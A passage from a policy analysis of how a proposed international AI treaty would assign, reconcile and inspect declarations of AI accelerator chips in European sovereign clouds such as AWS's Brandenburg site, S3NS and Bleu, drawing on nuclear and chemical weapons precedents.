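AWS's public figures give almost no indication of the number of chips. AWS (2026) announced its €7.8 billion investment without giving a number of accelerators or megawatts. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that the money covers the period to 2040. At the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $31,000 per H100, 1% of the investment would buy more than 2,000 H100s and 10% would buy more than 20,000. Haranas (2026) reports a larger figure of $18 billion for Germany in *AWS Bets $18B On Germany AI Data Center Boom Amid Public Backlash*, but this is even less helpful because it includes satellite internet and logistics.

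S3NS has stronger chips. It rents out H100s in groups of eight, according to Futurum Group's *S3NS & Sovereignty*. One customer, the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, finds this expensive for small jobs. Three groups in one building would pass MIRI's threshold. S3NS has also announced AI services due in the second half of 2026, and S3NS, Google Cloud and the consultancy Wavestone wrote a guide to using AI on the S3NS cloud (2026). It is unclear how many H100s S3NS has or how many accelerators Bleu has.

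Microsoft's ordinary European cloud regions are the clearest case. In 2024 the company announced plans to bring up to 25,000 advanced GPUs to France by the end of 2025 and 20,000 to Sweden. The number installed may differ, but sites of that size would matter under any serious proposal.

A higher threshold could leave out the smaller sovereign clouds. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a few racks of L4s would probably fall outside their scope. But Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centers with about 5,000 chips each could share one large training run. They expect cheating under a ban to take this form, so a treaty that exempted medium-sized sites would leave an obvious place to hide such a run.

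### Who has to declare under a treaty?

A treaty can assign the duty to declare by territory, so that Germany lists every covered site in Germany. It can also assign the duty by control, so that the United States lists every covered site that an American company runs, in any country. Or it can require declarations from both the state where a site is located and the state whose company runs it.

Article V of the MIRI draft makes each party responsible for chip clusters "within their jurisdiction", which could mean only its territory or also its companies' sites abroad. Article I mentions "borders and jurisdictions" separately, which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond a state's borders. But in an appendix on finding chips, Scher and colleagues tell each country to locate the clusters within its borders. An American lawyer could therefore argue that the Brandenburg facilities are Germany's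 responsibility, and a Chinese lawyer could argue that the United States has to declare them too.

The other duties in Article V fit the territorial reading better. A state must keep its declared clusters open to physical inspection and may have to move small ones into fewer buildings. Only Germany could guarantee that either duty would be met for clusters in Brandenburg.

Under an optional early stage of the MIRI plan, the duty to report would attach to the AI system instead of the building. The United States and China would exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers. If an American company ran such a system in Sweden, the United States might report the capacity there before Sweden had agreed to anything.

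Older arms control treaties offer clearer wording. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nuclear safeguards cover peaceful activities on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or "carried out under its control anywhere". Similar wording in an AI treaty could require both Germany and the United States to declare the Brandenburg facilities, depending on whether a government "controls" what its companies do. The NPT's drafters were thinking mainly of nuclear programs that governments run and facilities that governments license, so Washington could argue that Amazon's servers are not under its control.

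Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a state normally declares any chemical weapons it owns and any in places under its jurisdiction or control. But if another state owns the weapons and keeps them at a place under foreign control, such as a military base, the host state only reports that they are there, and the owner provides the full inventory. An AI agreement could reverse these roles for Brandenburg, where Amazon is a private company under German law. Germany would provide the inventory, and the United States would report that the site exists and has an American owner.

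*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft that would halt dangerous AI development, draws on principles from both these treaties. Belfield also considers both links in domestic regulation, asking how a government could supervise AI systems trained on its territory or by companies headquartered there. He describes American reporting rules from 2024 that applied to large foreign computing jobs in data centers owned by US companies. Such a rule could have covered Amazon's site in Germany, but President Trump revoked the executive order behind these rules in January 2025.

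### What could each state declare?

Three of the tests of a credible declaration are knowledge, authority and completeness, and their results vary with the degree of separation. The table shows these results on the assumption that each state has adopted a law requiring companies to report their accelerators.

| Service | Declaring state | Knowledge of the hardware | Authority over the operator | Completeness |
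|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's public cloud | Host state | Good, from Microsoft's local subsidiary | Strong | Covers sites in that country, whoever owns them |
| | United States | Very good, from Microsoft's central records | Strong over records, but no right of entry | Covers Microsoft's sites in every country |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Germany | Good, from the company that owns the infrastructure | Strong | Covers Brandenburg, but not the sites planned in three other countries |
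| | United States | Probably good, through Amazon's rights as owner | Indirect, through orders to Amazon | Covers all the sites if Amazon reports them |
| S3NS and Bleu | France | Good, especially for S3NS, which must keep an inventory | Strong | Covers both services |
| | United States | Weak, from Google, Microsoft and chip suppliers | Almost none | Could miss whole sites |

France has the best claim to declare S3NS and Bleu. If the United States declared these sites without French help, a guess based on Google's license fees would not satisfy a rival government that wanted to know whether a site had 3,000 chips or 5,000. The United States would also have no way to correct its mistakes.

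The choice is harder for Amazon's data centers in Brandenburg because Germany and the United States could each produce a good list. Germany's would be easier to check, since German officials could inspect the racks if they doubted the inventory. But the United States could more easily add the sites planned in other countries, because one order to Amazon's headquarters could cover them too.

Small AWS installations in customers' own buildings could be missing from both lists. A hospital with three eight-accelerator H100 servers in its basement would exceed MIRI's threshold but might not consider itself an AI data center. Amazon would probably know about the servers if it managed them, so they would be easier to find if the duty to declare fell on operators rather than on the owners of large buildings.

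China would also have a reason to want the American list. Scher and colleagues expect each side to suspect the other of hiding chips, and an ally's territory is an obvious place to look. If the United States declared only what was on American soil, China would have to rely on Germany's count of the chips at the Brandenburg site. It might trust that count more if the United States had separately listed the same site.

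### What does separation hide from the American owner?

Using a separate operator hides customers and their work from an American parent company much better than it hides chips. AWS keeps the sovereign cloud's usage metering in the EU, so Amazon's managers in Seattle could know that there are 10,000 accelerators in Brandenburg without knowing that an Italian laboratory had rented 2,000 of them for a month.

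Google would probably know even less about customers in France, because S3NS runs a cloud that is cut off from Google's own.

This wouldn't stop the United States from declaring the hardware, but would make it hard to declare how people use it. Under the MIRI draft, states would also have to report any training run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations before it starts, along with its code and data. Neither the company in Seattle nor the German operator could see inside the Italian laboratory's run, so only the laboratory could describe it fully.

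The draft's training rules apply to any "entity within its jurisdiction", so Italy would probably have to report the training run while Germany declared the chips. An inspector who saw only the Italian report would need to know which site the laboratory was using, so both states would have to identify the site in the same way.

The US government could still estimate how many accelerators had gone to Europe by combining several sets of records. It could demand sales records from Nvidia and other American chip designers, and it would have license records for any exports that needed its permission. Scher and colleagues would also collect records from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

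The records would be less reliable for finding a particular site. Suppose a French distributor bought 4,000 H100s and resold them to S3NS. Nvidia might know about the distributor but not which building the chips ended up in. Amazon designs its own accelerators, called Trainium, and installs them in its own data centers, so the records show no outside buyer. The government would have to ask Amazon or the factory that made the chips.

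France could supply what is missing from the American information, because it can find out what is in a building more easily than what every supplier sold. A credible declaration would combine French and American information.

### How could 14,000 chips become 24,000 or 4,000?

Suppose Europe has only two covered sites. An American company owns one, in Germany, with 10,000 accelerators. A French company owns the other, in France, and runs licensed American software on its 4,000 accelerators. These invented figures illustrate how much a treaty's wording could matter.

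| Rule | Germany declares | France declares | United States declares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 10,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| Control of the operator | 0 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 |
| Either link, and every state declares | 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 24,000 |
| Germany and the United States each leave the German site to the other | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

France declares 4,000 accelerators in every case because the site that holds them and its operator are both French. Only the German site is hard to assign to a state. If the treaty also treated a software license as control, the United States would declare those 4,000 as well, and the total would rise to 28,000.

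Joint ownership could cause similar problems. If one of Bleu's two owners were German instead of French, France and Germany might both declare the site, or neither might.

Omission is more dangerous than double counting because it is harder to detect. If double counting raised the total to 24,000, other governments would think Europe had 71% more chips than it did. That could distort negotiations over a limit on each side's computing capacity, but anyone who compared the two lists would soon notice that they described the same building. If omission reduced the total to 4,000, 71% of the chips would be missing, and comparing the lists would not reveal the error.

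The missing chips could also seriously weaken the agreement. MIRI estimates that 10,000 H100s could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the threshold above which it would ban training runs, in about 1.2 days. At that rate, the 4,000 chips in France would need about three days. A treaty should therefore prefer a rule that produces duplicate declarations over one that leaves some chips undeclared.

But governments might have a reason to keep the gap. If the agreement capped each state's computing capacity, neither Germany nor the United States would want the 10,000 accelerators to count against its own limit, so each could choose the reading of "jurisdiction" that assigned them to the other. Negotiators could remove this incentive by making the duty to declare a chip independent of whose limit it counts against.

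### How could the lists be matched?

The MIRI draft gives each party 120 days to submit a register of its chip clusters, and requires an update at least every 90 days. The register would include the location, type and number of chips, how they connect to one another, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. The agreement's technical body could use this information to correct the double count:

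1. It gives each site an identifier linked to its coordinates, and every state uses that identifier.
2. Germany and the United States each submit the serial numbers of the chips at the German site, and France submits those at the French one.
3. The technical body combines the lists and counts each serial number once.
4. It asks the states to explain any chip that appears on only one list when it should appear on both.

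In the example, Germany and the United States would submit the same 10,000 serial numbers:

10,000 + 10,000 + 4,000 − 10,000 = 14,000

Site identifiers alone would show that the two states had declared the same building. Serial numbers could also show where their lists of its contents differed. If Germany listed 10,000 accelerators and the United States 9,800, the technical body could ask about 200 specific chips rather than dispute the total.

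Comparing the two states' lists would not reveal a site that neither had declared. To find one, the technical body would need records from another source, such as chip suppliers. If suppliers' records contained 14,000 serial numbers and the states had declared only 4,000 of them, the body would know that 10,000 chips were undeclared. It could trace those chips through their buyers to Amazon and ask both Germany and the United States where they were. Belfield proposes a registry of unique chip identifiers, followed by records of each change of custody and random audits. These measures would make the search much easier.

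Even a perfect match between the German and US lists might not prove much. Germany could get its list from Amazon's infrastructure company and the United States from Amazon's headquarters. If both used the same internal database, an error or a lie in it would appear on both lists. Nvidia's sales records would be a better check because they come from another company, and inspecting a random sample of chips would be better still.

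Moving chips would cause more counting errors. Suppose Amazon sent 500 accelerators from Brandenburg to Portugal in mid-January. If Germany counted its chips on January 1 and Portugal counted on February 1, both would list the 500, and if the dates were reversed, neither would. The MIRI draft tries to prevent this by requiring 14 days' notice and approval before any transfer, including one within a country. Broken chips would stay on the register until the technical body had certified their destruction, so a company could not hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

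Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, exporting and importing states both declare their trade in certain chemicals, and even these simpler lists often disagree. Serial numbers should make chips easier to match than tonnes of a chemical, but small differences between honest lists would still be normal. The technical body would need a way to resolve them without treating each one as evidence of cheating.

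### Would a member state or the EU sign?

Germany and France would probably have to sign for their own territory, even if the EU joined too. The MIRI draft allows only states to be parties, so it would need an additional clause to let the EU join. The EU can make treaties in areas where it has legal powers, such as trade, but its member states remain responsible for national security. An agreement that covered both commercial clouds and military computers would involve the powers of both the EU and its member states. They have often signed such agreements together, as they did with the Paris Agreement on climate change.

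Nuclear safeguards show how the EU and its member states could divide the work. Companies in the EU report their civil nuclear material to the European Commission, which acts for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) and passes reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Germany and the other EU states without nuclear weapons are parties to a joint safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA. France, which has nuclear weapons, has a separate agreement that covers only the civil material it designates.

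A similar arrangement would suit Amazon's cloud particularly well. The Commission could collect one list for Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, so chips moved among them would be less likely to be missed or counted twice. Each government would still answer for the sites on its territory and add any military sites that the Commission could not count. Microsoft's data centers in Norway and Switzerland would need separate declarations because neither country is in the EU.

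The Commission would first need a law requiring companies to report their accelerators, because its register of data centers does not include them. A new EU law often takes two years or more to negotiate, far longer than the 120 days in the MIRI draft. Germany and France could pass national reporting laws more quickly, so they would probably make the first declarations, with the Commission taking over data collection later.

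## Which state could open them to inspectors, and what could the inspectors see?

Inspectors can enter a data center only if the host state agrees. With a suitable law, that state could make the operator admit them without American help, and they could then count the accelerators. To find out what the accelerators compute, the inspectors would also need cooperation from the customers and technical information from American companies.

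No AI agreement sets rules for inspecting these data centers. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest model, because its inspectors enter private factories whose products have civilian and military uses.

### The law Germany would need first

Suppose Germany has joined an AI agreement and declared 10,000 accelerators, in 1,250 servers, at Amazon's Brandenburg site. The agreement's inspectorate wants to check the figure.

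Germany would have to pass a law, as well as sign the agreement, before inspectors could enter. The Bundesregierung's *Ausführungsgesetz zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (1994), the federal government's bill to implement the chemical weapons treaty, explains that inspections interfere so much with private rights that they need a formal statute. Germany had already drafted a separate act for nuclear safeguards, the Bundesregierung's *Ausführungsgesetz zum Verifikationsabkommen* (1979). Britain also passed a statute, the Chemical Weapons Act of 1996, which gives the responsible ministry, DESNZ, its powers.

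The statute would have to specify who must let the inspectors in. The 1994 bill named only the holder of the premises. An amendment to Germany's act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024), also names the operator. An AI law would need to name both as long as Amazon rents some of its buildings. It should also cover the sister company that employs the people who run the cloud services, since inspectors may want to question them.

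### From request to report

If the inspectorate gave the German foreign ministry three days' notice of a visit, Germany would appoint an escort group. For inspections of civilian chemical plants, the escorts come from BAFA, the federal office for economic affairs and export control, and other federal authorities may join them. BAFA would also suit data center inspections, perhaps with specialists from the BSI, the cybersecurity office.

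The German government explains in its reasons for the 1994 bill that the chemical treaty gives inspectors no authority over a German company. If they want to see a document, they ask the leader of the escort group, who orders the company to produce it. The company can challenge the order but has to obey it in the meantime, so a lawsuit cannot delay the inspection.

Before the visit, Amazon's infrastructure company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and its delivery records. It also names a representative who can make decisions for the company on the spot. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that inspectors also get the names and credentials of everyone who will guide them.

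In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The men allegedly prepared for an inspection by setting up non-working copies of the missing servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

On Thursday, the inspectors choose servers at random from the inventory, find them in the racks, check that they work and read the serial numbers. If 25 of the 1,250 servers, or 2%, were dummies, opening 150 would expose at least one with a probability of about:

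1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup> ≈ 0.95

At ten minutes per server, five pairs of inspectors could check 150 servers sampled from Amazon's inventory in five hours. They would also have to choose racks on the floor and look them up in the inventory, because the first sample would miss any server Amazon left out.

Suppose two serial numbers do not match, and Amazon's technicians say they replaced the chips the week before and show the repair records. Their explanation is plausible, because data centers routinely replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, technicians in Brandenburg would replace 45 a year. Under the chemical weapons law, the company must instruct its staff to answer truthfully and completely, although employees may refuse to incriminate themselves.

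The inspectors then report the number of chips they checked, the discrepancies and Amazon's explanations. If doubts remain, the German law on chemical inspections requires the company to resolve them and accept a follow-up visit.

Germany does not need the consent of Amazon's American managers at any point. The managers could tell the German directors to resist, but the directors would break German law if they obeyed. The chemical weapons law is a poor model for the penalty because its maximum fine for refusing an inspection is only €20,000, which Amazon might willingly pay to keep inspectors out. A fine based on worldwide turnover, as in EU competition law, would be harder to ignore.

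The customers do not have to agree to a count either, but they would notice if someone switched off their servers. The inspectors could avoid most interruptions by choosing idle machines, though Amazon might then make dummy servers look busy so that they would not be chosen. A safer method would be for the inspectors to choose the servers first and for Amazon then to move any customer's work to other machines.

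### Why the United States cannot open the doors alone

Suppose instead that the United States and China have made an agreement without Germany. Congress could require Amazon to hand over its central records and to instruct its German directors to admit Chinese inspectors. But the inspectors would be doing official work on German territory, which requires Germany's permission even if the owner of the building invites them. Germany could refuse them visas or order Amazon's German companies to keep them out.

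The United States could still offer China remote evidence, such as Amazon's inventory of what it has in Germany. China would have to trust the American company's list because it could not visit the data centers to check.

### Fewer steps at a French-run site

France would also need a law for AI inspections, as it did in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. With that law in place, inspecting S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's software, would involve fewer companies.

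| Whose cooperation? | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Germany | France |
| Holder of the premises | A landlord, or Amazon's infrastructure company | Not public |
| Operator | Amazon's infrastructure company | S3NS |
| Staff | Partly employed by a sister company | S3NS's own employees |
| US company | Amazon could give the directors instructions and supply its own records | Google has no part in admitting inspectors |
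| Customers | Not needed for a count | Not needed for a count |

S3NS has no American parent that could tell its directors to resist an inspection, and it already keeps the detailed inventory that its French security qualification requires. But inspectors would have no central records like Amazon's to check that inventory against, so they would have to rely more on chip suppliers' records.

An inspection of Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software, would be similar. Bleu's customers are public bodies and critical companies, so its halls might contain more servers that the French government would not want foreigners to see.

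### Three levels of access

An inspection can cover the hardware, signs of how intensively customers use it, or the computations themselves. The local operator needs more outside help with each of these than with the one before.

| What inspectors check | What the operator can show alone | What needs the US developer | What needs the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Racks, serial numbers and inventory | Proof from the manufacturer that a working chip is genuine | Nothing |
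| Power, network traffic and logs | Meter readings, traffic volumes, and when machines started and stopped | Documentation or source code showing that the logs are reliable | Possibly permission to reveal its identity |
| What a workload computes | Very little | Firmware details and the means to check security keys | Code, data, models and encryption keys |

To count the chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming selected chips by attestation. A modern accelerator contains a unique secret key. The inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. An empty box with a serial number on it couldn't produce that signature. However, Nvidia, an American company, owns the records for its chips, and Amazon owns those for its own Trainium chips.

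Attestation can also help locate a chip between visits. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so if a chip replies to a server in Berlin within a millisecond, its distance is at most:

(200,000 × 0.001) / 2 = 100 kilometers

In practice, network delays make the estimate less precise and give someone trying to cheat some room to manipulate it. Nvidia is developing a version of this for its Blackwell chips. It would depend on Nvidia's software, and probably on Nvidia's servers, so Germany could not offer it alone.

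As a low-technology alternative, Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours of being asked, to show that the chips have not left the country. Under an AI agreement, a German government office could receive them instead.

### What power meters and logs could show

Electricity meters would show whether the accelerators were being heavily used. They would be much less useful for distinguishing a prohibited training run from permitted work, and Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could disguise one as the other.

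They describe a more promising method called compute accounting. The operator records how long each chip worked and for whom, inspectors verify as many of these uses as they can, and the operator then shows that too little time remains for a violation. Under the MIRI draft, for example, 10,000 H100s would need only about 1.2 days for a banned training run. As a share of a 30-day month, that is:

1.2 / 30 = 0.04

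The inspectors would therefore have to account for at least 96% of the chips' time to rule out a banned run. The draft also requires states to report runs a hundredth of that size, and to rule out an unreported one, the inspectors would have to account for 99.96% of the time. Amazon's billing records might be that accurate, but they show only who rented the machines. A customer that rented 500 accelerators to design medicines could have trained a language model on them.

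The logs also need checking because Amazon's software produces them. S3NS's engineers can read Google's source code, so they could explain its logs to inspectors without Google's help if the license allowed it. Amazon's European staff have a replica of Amazon's source code for emergencies and might do the same if Germany required it.

Another option is to limit what the hardware can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. The slow links can carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any customer's code. This limit would work well in a sealed cloud, but it would also block large training runs that the agreement permitted.

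### When even the operator cannot look

Amazon's staff cannot see into its Nitro servers, so Amazon cannot show inspectors whether a customer is running a hospital database or training a prohibited model. S3NS and Bleu face a similar obstacle when customers hold their own encryption keys.

Amazon could remove the protection, but spies and American investigators could then use the same opening as the inspectors, and European customers would lose much of what they paid for. The inspectors therefore need to get evidence about a computation without being given the model or the data.

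The first source of this evidence is the customer. Its own government could require it to describe the work and answer questions. The inspectorate would then have to check that the customer had told the truth, and researchers have proposed three main technical ways to do this.

### Attestation of software

Attestation can cover the program a machine runs as well as its chip. When the machine starts, its security hardware computes and signs a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The inspector compares the signed hash with the hash of an approved program. The approved program could record how many operations a customer used for training without revealing the model.

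Baker and colleagues write that some of the necessary features are already common in AI chips, but they see unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The inspectors would also depend on Amazon or Nvidia to explain the firmware and vouch for the keys. A Chinese inspector might suspect that the US government had secretly told either company to approve a false result.

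### Trusted monitoring devices

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on the cables linking a cluster to the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device computes hashes of all the data entering and leaving the cluster.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the full data.
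3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a separate, secure facility.
4. The facility confirms that the data match the hashes and repeats the computation to see whether it gives the recorded answers.

If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 at random would reveal at least one with a probability of about:

1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 0.96

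The design's main political advantage is that neither side has to trust the other's processor. Passive splitters copy the light in the optical fibers, so each side can watch what the device sends without interfering with the other's view.

But Cankaya and colleagues designed it mainly for a company that runs its own chatbot, which can store its own records and keys. In Brandenburg, many unrelated customers encrypt their traffic before it reaches Amazon's network. The device could hash the encrypted data, but every customer would have to keep its keys and hand them to the secure facility when asked. The method would be much easier to use in a separate hall with one AI customer.

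It also leaves a gap, because AI systems' answers vary slightly for technical reasons and a cheat could hide information in the variations. In the worst case calculated, a cheat could smuggle 40 million bits per second out of a cluster of 200,000 accelerators, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, this would take about 46 days with 10,000 accelerators. As of June 2026 nobody had demonstrated the device in hardware, although a small team could probably build a first version in a few months.

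### Re-running part of the work

The inspectors could also repeat selected parts of a declared training run and compare the results. The customer would send the code, data and saved copies of the model to a data center that all sides trusted not to leak them. If the customer had declared a small medical model but trained a large language model, the results should not match.

Repeating a computation can also give a slightly different result, even if the operator is honest, because the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the rounding. Cankaya and colleagues report that many systems that run finished models already give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. They also report that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes results repeatable under a wider range of conditions.

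The trusted data center is harder to provide. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done. Germany might offer a site, but the United States and China would each want to inspect every chip there.

None of these methods would be ready in 2026 for an inspection that had to withstand deliberate cheating by a state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes surprise visits, hardware testing and monitoring for active deception, and the scale's creators consider it not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

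Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner, because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think the effectiveness of both would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. In a sealed cloud, inspectors would learn more from the customer's engineers than from Amazon's, who don't know what the customer is running.

### Objections to letting inspectors in

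Germany might object that a server hall contains state secrets. The defense ministry could rent machines in the same building as a car company, and a Chinese inspector walking past might learn which racks the ministry used.

The chemical weapons treaty deals with such objections through managed access. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers, log off computers and limit how many rooms inspectors can choose to enter. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to a sensitive area. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US government's Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also allows only specially designated inspectors to carry out challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects a violation.

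In Brandenburg, the escorts could cover the screens and customer labels but leave the chips' serial numbers visible. The inspectors could then include the defense ministry's accelerators in their count without learning which ones they were. If even the number of those accelerators were secret, managed access would not help much, and the agreement would need a special rule for military machines.

If the company keeps a room closed, the German chemical weapons law requires it to show in some other way that nothing prohibited happened there. The company might use power readings to show that the room couldn't hold a thousand accelerators. If the leader of the escorts is not satisfied, the company has to open the room.

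Amazon might also object that competitors could learn how it arranges its halls or builds its servers. Germany could settle some of this beforehand in a site agreement with the inspectorate that specifies where inspectors may walk and what they may photograph. When such an agreement is required for a chemical plant, BAFA has to consult the company before negotiating it. According to AWS, the sovereign cloud has its own European security center, whose leader is responsible for supporting regulators on security matters. That person could help draw up the rules for inspectors.

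Customers and licensors may worry more about leaks after the inspectors leave. Under the German law on chemical weapons inspections, the state is liable if an inspector infringes someone's rights, and in some cases if the inspectorate's staff disclose confidential information. Similar rules for AI would let a customer bring a claim against Germany rather than an international organization. But money would be poor compensation for a stolen model, so the inspectors should never receive a copy.

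### American controls on showing technology to foreigners

The United States could object to an inspection even if nothing left the building, because under its export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can count as an export. The rules can also apply to American technology abroad, so Amazon's German company might need a US license before explaining a chip's firmware to a Chinese inspector.

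Foreign inspectors do not necessarily learn export-controlled technology by seeing a machine. They could normally read serial numbers without a problem, but they might learn controlled technology by studying the code that protects a chip's secret key. Escorts could therefore let them count the chips while keeping technical manuals and opened circuit boards out of sight.

This solution works less well for workload checks, because the inspectors need technical details to judge whether the evidence is reliable. The US Commerce Department could license the release of specific information to named inspectors. Its rules already contain an exception for certain exports for chemical weapons inspections, and an AI agreement could use that exception as a model.

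### Who could obstruct whom?

If Germany offered access and the United States objected, it could withhold American staff, technical information and software updates. German officials and the inspectors could still count the chips, read the electricity meters and question staff living in Germany. They would probably have to do without attestation, because they could not make Nvidia or Amazon's American engineers explain it.

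At S3NS, France would have even more freedom to arrange a count, because French ownership makes it harder for Washington to obstruct inspectors' entry. But France would also struggle to verify workloads without help from Nvidia and perhaps Google, since French ownership does much less to replace American technical knowledge.

If the United States made the offer and Germany objected, inspectors could not visit the data centers. Washington could supply only records and signals from the chips, and German law might stop Amazon's local staff from helping. If Germany made the offer and the United States objected, Washington could obstruct the inspection mainly by limiting what the inspectors learned.

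An offer from the host state alone would last long enough for a count this year. It would be a weaker promise to verify training runs for ten years, because inspectors would need new technical information whenever Amazon changed its servers or Nvidia released a new chip.

### A three-way agreement

Germany, the United States and the inspectorate could avoid some of these problems by signing one agreement for the sites that American companies own. Germany would promise entry and escorts. The United States would promise to make Amazon cooperate, license the necessary technical information and not punish anyone for helping. The inspectorate would accept limits on what its staff could see, copy and take home.

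| | Germany acts alone | Three-way agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Germany can guarantee it | Germany can guarantee it |
| Chip count | German inventory, checked by random samples | The same, plus Amazon's central records and attestation |
| Workload checks | Mostly what customers agree or have to reveal | Customers' evidence, plus American technical help |
| American obstruction | Lawful under US law in many cases | Would break a promise to Germany and the inspectorate |
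| Time needed | A national law | A national law and negotiations with Washington |

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a good precedent from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a class of missiles, and some of the American ones were at bases in West Germany and four other European countries. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with all five, and each also gave the Soviet Union its consent to inspections. Soviet inspectors could then visit American bases in those countries.

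The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows responsibility to be split between two states. Its verification rules, as set out on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, distinguish the inspected state from the host state because one country may have a facility on another's territory. Amazon's data centers are a less obvious case because a private company owns them, so an AI agreement would have to specify what the company's home state must do for inspectors.

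A three-way agreement would not bind either government permanently. A later US president could withdraw, and a later German government could change the law. The parties could require a year's notice and oblige the United States to keep providing technical information during that year, so that the inspectors could make a last count and update their methods before the information stopped.

France would need less from the United States for S3NS and Bleu. It could sign an agreement with the inspectorate alone to allow chip counts, and bring in the United States only for workload checks. Germany could also start with chip counts by passing a law that allowed them without American consent, then negotiate the technical help while inspectors were visiting Brandenburg.
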